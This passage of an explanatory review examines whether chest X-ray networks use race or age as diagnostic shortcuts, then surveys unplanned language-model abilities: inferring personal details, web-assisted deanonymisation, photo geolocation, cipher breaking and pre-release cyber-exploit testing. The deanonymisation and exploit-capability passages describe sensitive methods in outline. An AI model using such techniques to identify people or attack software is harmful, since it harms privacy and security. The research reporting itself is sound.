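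A training setting can affect both the encoding and the gap, so a correlation across networks doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppose one setting produces networks that measure the heart more precisely. Because hearts change with age, a probe could then predict age more accurately from those networks. If older patients' illnesses involve the heart more often, the networks would also detect more illness in older patients than in younger ones. Age encoding and the age gap would rise together, even though the networks were responding to signs of disease rather than to age.

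Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it. Yet they write in their abstract that the study confirms that medical AI "leverages demographic shortcuts", which these correlations cannot establish.

### How much of the gap comes from the test set?

Glocker and colleagues asked whether error gaps would remain if the groups in the test set were more alike. In CheXpert, Black patients are 5 to 8 years younger on average than White and Asian patients, and a smaller share of their X-rays show fluid around the lungs (33%, compared with 41% for White patients).

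Such differences can produce a racial gap even if the network doesn't use race, just as differences in the X-ray view can. If a network misses illness more often in younger patients, it will miss illness more often in a group with more young patients. Giving both groups the same mix of ages removes the gap.

The researchers built new test sets by repeatedly drawing X-rays from the original one, so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. They kept one cut-off for all patients. These are the results on CheXpert:

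| Measure | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a finding whom the network marked "no finding" | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Balanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Patients with fluid whom the network detected | Original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| | Balanced | 78% | 80% | 72% |

Balancing the groups by age and disease removed the racial gap for "no finding". On MIMIC-CXR, it reduced the false-positive rate for Black patients from 25% to 21%, close to the 20% for White patients. If the networks had relied heavily on race itself, balancing should not have helped so much. They could still have relied on age, because balancing only prevents an age effect from showing up as a racial gap.

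For fluid around the lungs, the gap hardly changed. The AUC on the balanced test set was also lower for Black patients (0.85) than for White (0.87) or Asian patients (0.88), so the network was slightly worse at distinguishing ill from healthy Black patients. The network's use of race could contribute to this, but so could inaccurate labels. Glocker and colleagues warn that if doctors systematically misdiagnose one group, resampling can't correct the error.

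Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's X-rays. The gaps stayed almost the same whichever hospital had supplied the training data. For example, the false-positive rate for "no finding" among Black patients in Boston was 25% for both networks. They take this as a sign that the gaps come from the make-up of the test set. But at both hospitals, "no finding" is more common among Black patients than White patients, and fluid is less common. Both networks could therefore have learned the same shortcut, so this test is weaker evidence than the resampling.

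### Inspecting the features

The network that Glocker's team trained on disease, sex and race labels together was no better at diagnosis than the ordinary networks. Its AUCs for "no finding" and fluid were within about 0.01 of theirs. If knowing a patient's race helped with diagnosis, adding race labels to the training should have improved the results.

The labels would add nothing if the ordinary network was already using race. Glocker and colleagues answer this objection by noting that a probe on the ordinary network predicts race much less accurately than the combined network does. That makes full use of race unlikely, but the ordinary network could still make limited use of the weaker signal.

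They then examined the features with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which patients' features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In the ordinary network, the first direction separated patients with fluid from those with no finding. Plots of the features showed no obvious pattern by race or sex, but younger patients clustered with the "no finding" patients.

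In the combined network, the first direction reflected mostly sex, the second mostly disease, and the third and fourth mostly race. The researchers concluded that the features most useful for predicting disease, sex and race were largely unrelated to one another.

This inspection can miss a dependence because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the diagnosis most. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects the output as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 if the head gives it ten times the weight. Researchers also interpret plots differently. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports some apparent separation by sex, age and race in its plots, although its probe's AUC for race was 0.77, about the same as Glocker's.

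Statistical tests found differences that weren't obvious in the plots. Even with balanced test data, the ordinary network's scores for fluid were distributed differently for Black and White patients (p = 0.00025). Glocker and colleagues reported that they "could not find strong evidence" that race was used directly or indirectly, but that they might have missed weak associations.

### Same ranking, different error rates

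Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, investigated whether networks are worse at ranking some groups' X-rays, or rank them equally well but give one group higher scores overall. Using frozen features from each of nine public image models, they fitted a simple classifier for each of 13 findings, 117 in total. Each classifier had one cut-off for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set.

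None of the 117 classifiers had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within any hospital that recorded race. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. The median difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding on MIMIC-CXR, and 6 on CheXpert.

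The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed disease. On MIMIC-CXR, this was true of 60 of the 117 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance. The original underdiagnosis audit found a similar trade-off. We would expect this trade-off if one group's scores were simply lower.

A shift in scores can leave the AUC unchanged. In an invented example, group A has two healthy patients who score 1 and 3, and two ill patients who score 2 and 4. Group B's scores are each 1.5 lower.

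| | Healthy patients | Ill patients | AUC | Ill patients detected with a cut-off of 1.75 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 0.75 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Group B | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A hospital could fix this by lowering the cut-off for group B, without retraining the network. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cut-offs first, but did not test this correction. Lotter's correction for the X-ray view worked similarly.

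This table could come from a network that recognised group B patients and subtracted 1.5 from their scores. It could also come from a network that ignored group membership, if group B's illnesses were milder and its healthy patients had fewer abnormalities. Where the gap appears therefore doesn't show what caused it, and equal AUCs don't rule out use of race.

The false-alarm differences were just as common in classifiers built on a randomly initialised network, so they don't depend on anything the backbone learned. But random features still carry some information about race, and a classifier trained on them could use it, so this control also can't show whether diagnostic models use the demographic information they encode.

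Lotfinia and colleagues also caution that a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality. On MIMIC-CXR, the median racial difference in AUC was 0.060, but for a typical classifier the difference had to be about 0.082 to reach significance, so some of the smaller differences could be real.

### Removing race from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether diagnostic models use the patient information they encode, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They studied six image models on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient attributes, they estimated how the models' features changed with the attribute and subtracted that change. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining features and measured how much its AUC fell for each of ten findings.

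| Attribute removed | Probe's AUC for the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to decode from the model than race, but removing information about it reduced performance 12 times as much. The size of the reduction depended much more on how closely an attribute was associated with the findings than on how strongly the model encoded it. Age was both strongly encoded and associated with the findings, and removing it lowered performance by 0.012.

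Removing race also barely changed the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat as well increased the gap to 0.079.

These results show that the classifiers can still rank patients accurately without most of the linear information about race. They are weaker evidence about whether the original classifiers used race to shift scores up or down, because such a shift would not change the AUC within a racial group. The removal was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still identify race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to linear use.

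Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, report that encoding strength doesn't predict which patients are vulnerable to privacy attacks. They measured how easily an attacker could work out whether a patient's X-rays had been in the training data, so their finding doesn't directly contradict Yang's.

Researchers trained 200 small classifiers on frozen features, each on a random half of the patients. For each patient, they compared the scores from classifiers that had trained on that patient with the scores from those that had not. On CheXpert, how strongly the features encoded a patient's age, sex or race was barely correlated with how clearly the scores revealed whether a classifier had trained on that patient. The correlations were at most 0.035 in absolute value. They are not evidence for or against the classifiers using race to diagnose.

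The same paper contains a more relevant experiment. When Askari and Golnari removed linear information about age, sex and race from the features and trained new classifiers, some of the gaps in missed illness shrank:

| Gap in missed illness | Image model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40, compared with the largest age group | BiomedCLIP | 16.7 points | 5.4 points |
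| | RAD-DINO | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Black patients, compared with White | BiomedCLIP | 9.5 points | 4.4 points |
| | RAD-DINO | 10.6 points | 9.6 points |

The reduction for younger patients appeared in all three runs on BiomedCLIP. This suggests that the classifiers had used features linked to age, which disadvantaged young patients who were ill. The racial gap on BiomedCLIP also shrank, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the effect was real. The researchers removed all three attributes together, so they can't trace the changes to any one of them.

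### Why erasing an attribute can create a new gap

Both removal methods at least approximately equalise the groups' average features. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this causes a problem whenever the attribute is associated with the disease. In that case, no method can make a linear probe fail to predict the attribute both among all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis while also preserving the linear signal for the disease.

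Suppose a feature is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, and that 60% of group A and 20% of group B are ill. The feature averages 0.6 in group A and 0.2 in group B. If other features reveal the group, an eraser can equalise the averages by subtracting 0.4 from everyone in group A:

| | Ill | Healthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The overall averages now match, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the feature reveals which group each belongs to. With a cut-off of 0.8, the network would miss every ill patient in group A, although the original feature would have caught them all. Deleting the feature would avoid this but would also remove the disease signal.

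He and colleagues propose equalising the averages separately among patients with and without the disease. In the example, those averages already match, so their method would leave the feature unchanged. They tested it on chest tubes and pneumothorax rather than race, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost through ordinary erasure. The theorem also gives reason for caution about the results of Kim's and Askari's experiments, since erasure can alter the disease signal as well as the demographic one.

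### Training networks to encode less

Developers can also discourage a network from learning demographic information in the first place. In adversarial training, a second head tries to predict the patient's group from the features. The second head learns to reduce its own error, while the backbone learns to reduce

*L* = *L*(disease) − *λL*(group),

where each *L* on the right is a prediction error and *λ* sets how much the second one matters. The minus sign rewards the backbone for features that help with diagnosis but make the group hard to predict. Reweighting leaves the features free to encode the group, but makes some groups count for more during training, such as small groups or the one with the highest current error.

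Yang and colleagues tried both approaches. The rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. The best adversarial and reweighted networks closed that gap on new patients from the same hospital, with similar AUCs.

Other measures got worse. For "no finding", networks with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the actual rates. If a well-calibrated network gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being healthy, about 30 of them should be healthy. A network may equalize error rates by making its probabilities less accurate for one group.

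In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) instead distorted the training images. They randomly rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. These distortions made race harder to predict, even for networks trained to predict it. The AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.94 to 0.71 for Asian patients. Diagnostic networks trained on distorted images also encoded less demographic information.

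The effect on fairness was much smaller. Averaged over ten findings, the gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 4.5 points either way on each figure. The gap between age groups fell from 20.8 to 17.9 points and the gap between the sexes from 2.7 to 2.1, also with wide uncertainty. The gap in AUC between age groups rose slightly.

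Two results also count against the idea that the distortions narrowed the gaps by hiding demographic information. Networks trained to predict sex from distorted images still had an AUC of 0.99, yet the gap between the sexes fell by the largest proportion. And when Wang and colleagues left the diagnostic network unchanged and averaged its predictions over 12 distorted copies of each test image, the racial gap fell further, to 4.7 points. That network had been trained on ordinary images, so its training had done nothing to stop it from encoding race.

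*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reports a 59% reduction in encoded demographic structure on its own measure, with a slight loss of AUC. Reducing the encoding is only a step toward fairness, however, and Wang's results show that a large reduction can produce little improvement in fairness.

### Fairness often fails to carry over to other hospitals

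A network that is fair at one hospital may be unfair at another. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston-trained networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less consistently.

When the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, networks' fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere were almost perfectly correlated (R = 0.98). When the label was pneumothorax and the attribute was sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

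One network trained on CheXpert missed illness in men and women at nearly the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from another hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. Developers can't design a fairness correction for such a change in advance if they have no data from the new hospital.

The researchers then compared eight rules for choosing a network using only data from the original hospital. They tested the rules on 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute. On average, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. Among the training methods, an adversarial one did best.

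This is better evidence of use than the original correlation, because adversarial training deliberately reduces encoding. If a network relies on an association between age and disease that holds only in Boston, weakening its access to age should improve its diagnoses elsewhere. But adversarial training can also change other features. Rasal, Kori and Glocker (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification*, similarly found that diagnosis generalized better to other collections when they trained networks to ignore race, sex and the X-ray view. Since the view differs between hospitals, some of that improvement might come from ignoring the view rather than race or sex.

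The reported p-values for Yang's comparison are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 combinations can't produce. The team presumably applied the test to its 1,000 random resamples of those combinations, which would make the difference look far more certain than it is. Race is also missing from four of the five outside collections, so the results for race depend on CheXpert alone.

### Turning the encoding up and down

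Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, came closest to a causal experiment. They gave diagnostic networks a second head to predict age or race and varied how its error affected the backbone during training. The settings ranged from rewarding the backbone for encoding the attribute to penalising it for doing so, as in adversarial training. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings and measured how fairness changed with encoding.

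For fluid around the lungs, they also changed the training data. In one version, they dropped X-rays selectively so that patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without. In another, they removed the age difference.

| Training data | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| Larger age difference | 0.67 |
| No age difference | −0.12 (not significant) |

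Networks that encoded age about equally well could differ greatly in fairness, depending on whether age helped to predict the label during training. Their performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age when the training data was balanced, and by 47% when it was skewed.

The method also gave no clear evidence of a shortcut in a case where one seemed likely. A network for diagnosing skin conditions encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on the gap in performance between age groups.

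Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between encoding of race and unfairness in networks that detected an enlarged heart on CheXpert. This is the best evidence so far that diagnostic networks can use race as a shortcut. But some of their networks had been rewarded for encoding race, unlike ordinary diagnostic networks. The correlation covers the whole range of settings, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on race. The second head may also have changed features unrelated to race.

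### Which experiments would show use?

Kim's and Askari's teams removed demographic information and then trained new classifiers, which shows how well a classifier can perform without that information. To find out whether a finished network's existing head uses it, researchers can alter the features without retraining the network or changing the cut-off, then count how many diagnoses change.

For a network whose head computes a weighted sum, the effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let *δ* be the average difference in features between Black and White patients who have the same disease, age and X-ray view, and let *w* be the head's weights. Adding *δ* to a patient's features changes the score by

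Δ*s* = *w*₁*δ*₁ + *w*₂*δ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*δ*ₙ.

In the earlier network with two features, this change is zero. Researchers could compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. A large Δ*s* would show that the head responds to features that distinguish the groups, but some of those features might reflect unrecorded differences in how ill the patients are. Editing a single feature of the image would show more specifically what the head responds to.

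A stronger design would change the training data as Brown did, but with race as the variable. Researchers could draw three training sets of equal size from one X-ray collection, keeping ages, views and severity of disease similar across racial groups. The disease would be more common among Black patients in one set, more common among White patients in another, and equally common in the third. Researchers would then train several networks on each set and test them all on the same patients.

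If Black patients' scores rose and fell with the disease rate among Black patients in the training data, the networks must have learned to use race or something closely tied to it. Differences in how ill the test patients are couldn't explain the change, because every network would be tested on the same X-rays. Comparing the balanced networks with networks trained on a same-sized sample with the hospital's natural disease rates could then give an estimate of how much of the gap in an ordinary network comes from this shortcut.

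## Which unplanned abilities of language models came to light, and how?

Language models can do several things that their developers did not train them to do and sometimes did not know about. The ability most like reading race from an X-ray is inferring personal details about people from their writing. Outside researchers and users discovered some of these abilities by asking new questions of models that were already public. Developers found others, including the most dangerous ones, in their own tests.

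### Personal details in ordinary posts

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can infer personal details that people never meant to disclose. In one example, a commenter mentions always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, correctly answered Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

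The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They read each user's comments, recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, and rated how sure they were. This took about 112 hours and produced 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses at each attribute. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses matched in 95.2%.

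| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The labels are the researchers' own inferences, so these scores measure agreement with a careful human reader. The test excluded any attribute that no person could infer, so it could not have revealed an ability like the one in X-rays, where networks succeed at a task that specialists fail. The closest case was a set of 51 labels that the researchers could infer only from the names of the forums, which the models did not see. GPT-4 got many of these right from the text alone.

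The larger change was in speed and cost. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work 240 times faster than people and at one-hundredth of the cost.

A language model predicts the next word better if it can infer facts about the writer. Someone in Melbourne is more likely than someone in Houston to follow "waiting for a" with "hook turn". Training therefore rewards such inferences even if nobody labels text with the writer's home town. Researchers had also been building programs to guess authors' age and sex for years, so "unintended" describes this ability better than "unanticipated".

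The team also ran an ablation, using a commercial anonymising tool to replace every place, name, date, age and organisation it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% but was still about 55% because, as with the X-rays, less obvious clues remained, in this case slang and local habits.

Anonymising helped most with the attributes that the researchers had found easiest to infer, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the hardest attributes, it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%. But that smaller drop seems to be a difference of only one correct answer, from nine out of 13 to eight.

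Later work moved from inferring people's attributes to identifying them by name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, where people list their careers under their real names. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and handles, and gave the summary to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people and named the wrong person 25 times, costing $1 to $4 per profile.

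Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. They also tested the model on 33 interviews with scientists, from a collection that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The model suggested names for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, although they could not fully verify them.

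Like Staab's team, they think the models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would recognise, but at a lower cost. Few researchers work on this risk. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research concentrates too much on models memorising their training data, found that only 5.8% of the published work it surveyed dealt with indirect inference of personal attributes.

### A chatbot's internal estimate of its user

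A model that can infer a person's age when asked might also do so while helping with something else. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such estimates inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot whose weights Meta had published.

They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status and write 13,900 conversations. They ended each one with the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", or the same sentence with another attribute. They then fitted linear probes to predict the attribute from the 5,120 features the chatbot computed at the last word. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held back from training.

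Those scores are probably too high. The prompt told the model playing the user to make the conversation reflect the user's gender, which invites stereotypes. A program that only counted words might also have scored well. Chen's team points out that accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the chatbot's processing made the attributes easier to read. A probe of the same network with random weights, like the one Glocker's team used for X-rays, would have tested this more directly.

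The researchers then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' estimates during a conversation, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college and beyond, female" would have been right more often, at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

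The evidence that the chatbot uses the information is better. While the chatbot wrote its answers, Chen and colleagues added a scaled direction, taken from a probe, to its features in ten layers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions twice, pushing the features in opposite directions, for example towards high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then matched the two answers to the correct groups for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

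Some of the effects were unpleasant. The chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. After a push towards low status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Pushing a feature strongly shows how the chatbot can respond to it, but is weaker evidence about what happens in a normal conversation. One man's experience is suggestive, though. The dashboard wrongly listed him as female, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses, so the probe had apparently detected the chatbot's own mistake about his gender.

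Two later studies use conversations in which the user never states their group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) fitted probes with an extra category for users who had revealed nothing, and applied the probes when the user introduced themselves and again after one, three and six more rounds.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether hints from the user change what a model recommends. They wrote conversations matched by topic, 50 for each group, with or without hints such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

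All five models tested changed their recommendations when given hints that the user was Black or a child, but none did when given hints that the user was White, perhaps because the default recommendations already resembled those for White users. Larger changes in the model's features came with larger changes in its recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

Yan's team then removed the direction associated with a hint from the model's features while it was answering, without retraining it. In some models and for some attributes, this suppressed the effect, often more successfully than telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction occasionally increased stereotyping. No one has yet run a test like this on a finished X-ray network, so the evidence that models use such information is stronger for language models, at least for film recommendations by fairly small ones.

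### Where was this photograph taken?

Many language models now accept images as well as text, and some can work out where a photograph was taken. *GeoShield* (2025) describes this as "an unexpected proficiency", since developers did not explicitly train the models for it. But web captions often name the place in the picture, so the models probably received plenty of indirect training.

In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested how well 25 of these models could identify where images were taken, using four image collections. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling those posted on social media. Testing only the street scenes would have led an evaluator to underestimate the risk to the people most likely to be affected.

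*Not Where You Think* (2026) examined which clues models use to locate a photograph, using 525 ordinary photographs from around the world with the metadata and obvious identifiers removed. Broad features of a scene mainly narrowed down the general area, while the models relied more on small, distinctive details to find the precise location. The researchers could therefore mislead several models by editing a few of those details to suggest a different place. This would be much harder with a signal as spread out as race in a chest X-ray.

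### What outsiders found by asking differently

One of the best-known discoveries came from changing only the wording of a prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues gave arithmetic questions to an OpenAI model that was already public and added "Let's think step by step." Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of word problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set.

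Because a language model produces each word from the text so far, it can use intermediate results it has written to produce later words. The weights were the same with and without these written steps, which means earlier tests had underestimated what the model could do. Developers have since made step-by-step reasoning a standard part of training, so the ability is no longer unplanned.

The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that people using general-purpose models produced dozens of new solutions to historical ciphers in autumn 2026. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and needed to know "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

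A model needed even less human guidance to break a message encrypted with the Enigma machine, which the German military used in the Second World War. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which a user asked the model to try the unbroken messages on a website. The model chose one message as the most promising and guessed that it contained a place name, "ROSENOW", written twice. It then wrote software to simulate the machine and search for settings consistent with that guess, and found the key.

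These results are much easier to trust than a high AUC. If a page of symbols decodes into a coherent account of troop positions, luck is a very poor explanation, and anyone with the key can repeat the decoding. The model also can't have memorised a solution that nobody had published.

The decipherments are less clear examples of unanticipated abilities. Church says the traditional methods already worked but took so long that historians left many ciphers alone. Researchers were also building specialised AI models for the task. The surprise was how little expertise a person needed once the general models were good enough. News reports also favour successes, since a user whose cipher stays unsolved has nothing to announce. Tomokiyo's list is useful because it existed beforehand and includes the failures. Tomokiyo thinks some of the remaining ciphers could remain unsolved for years because there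 is too little relevant material to work from.

### What developers found before release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tests. To break into software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that could be abused, and then write an exploit, a program that abuses it.

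An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

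The researchers usually put the model on an isolated computer with a program's source code and told it, more or less, to find a security flaw. They preferred flaws that nobody had reported, because the model couldn't have memorised those from its training data. The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

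Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Training a model to write and repair code teaches it much of what an attacker needs. The word "explicitly" also leaves open whether the training tasks included security problems.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, but that the model still improved substantially at them. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding vulnerabilities but stayed far behind at exploiting them. In the Opus 5 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says any cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains". It uses similar wording for Sonnet 5, a weaker model.

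Opus 5 is the best evidence that skill at finding flaws can arise as a by-product. It is weaker evidence about skill at exploiting them, where Mythos 5 still has a large lead. That lead could come from greater general ability or from different training, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

The jump may also be larger for one skill than the other. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and found it a step up from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

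The evidence is less clear for finding vulnerabilities. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already searched.

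The abilities were unintended, by Anthropic's account, but only partly unanticipated. The company was already running cyber tests on each new model, and scores were rising. Its staff seem not to have expected the abilities to improve so quickly. A month earlier, they had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently, to mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards.

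Anthropic and OpenAI were deliberately testing for this kind of ability. They say they do so to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time to act. They told the US government and are withholding the methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how much human help the models had. Both companies are also adding safeguards to the models they use internally, since an ability can do harm before public release.

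### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that some abilities do not grow steadily with a model's size. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that developers could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores rose sharply from that size up.

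Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time), and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

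| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of errors falls steadily, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. With 100 questions, the model in the 60% row would more often than not get none right, and its developers might conclude it had no ability at all.

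Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also deliberately produced sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

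This explains many of the curves, but the abilities can still be harmful or hard to foresee. The strict score is often the one that matters, since an exploit that is 90% correct usually doesn't work. A smooth score also measures only a particular task, so researchers can't use it to foresee an ability that nobody has thought to measure. The ability to read race from X-rays could have improved smoothly before 2021 without anyone noticing.

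Some sudden improvements also remain when performance is scored differently. Du, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that, even with smoother measures, performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until the model's overall prediction error fell below a threshold.

Attempts to predict these abilities have had mixed results. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared existing public models and found that several supposedly sudden abilities follow an S-shaped curve, which they could forecast from weaker models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues got early warning of an ability by fine-tuning small models on the task, because fine-tuned models start to succeed at a smaller size.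 But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance followed a simple predictable law in only 39% of the cases they examined.

Scoring has the same effect in the tests of Mythos Preview, a recent model. The increase from two Firefox exploits to 181 looks like a new ability. Anthropic also runs a graded test in which models attack about a thousand open-source projects and are scored on the worst crash they cause, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two tiers and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten programs.

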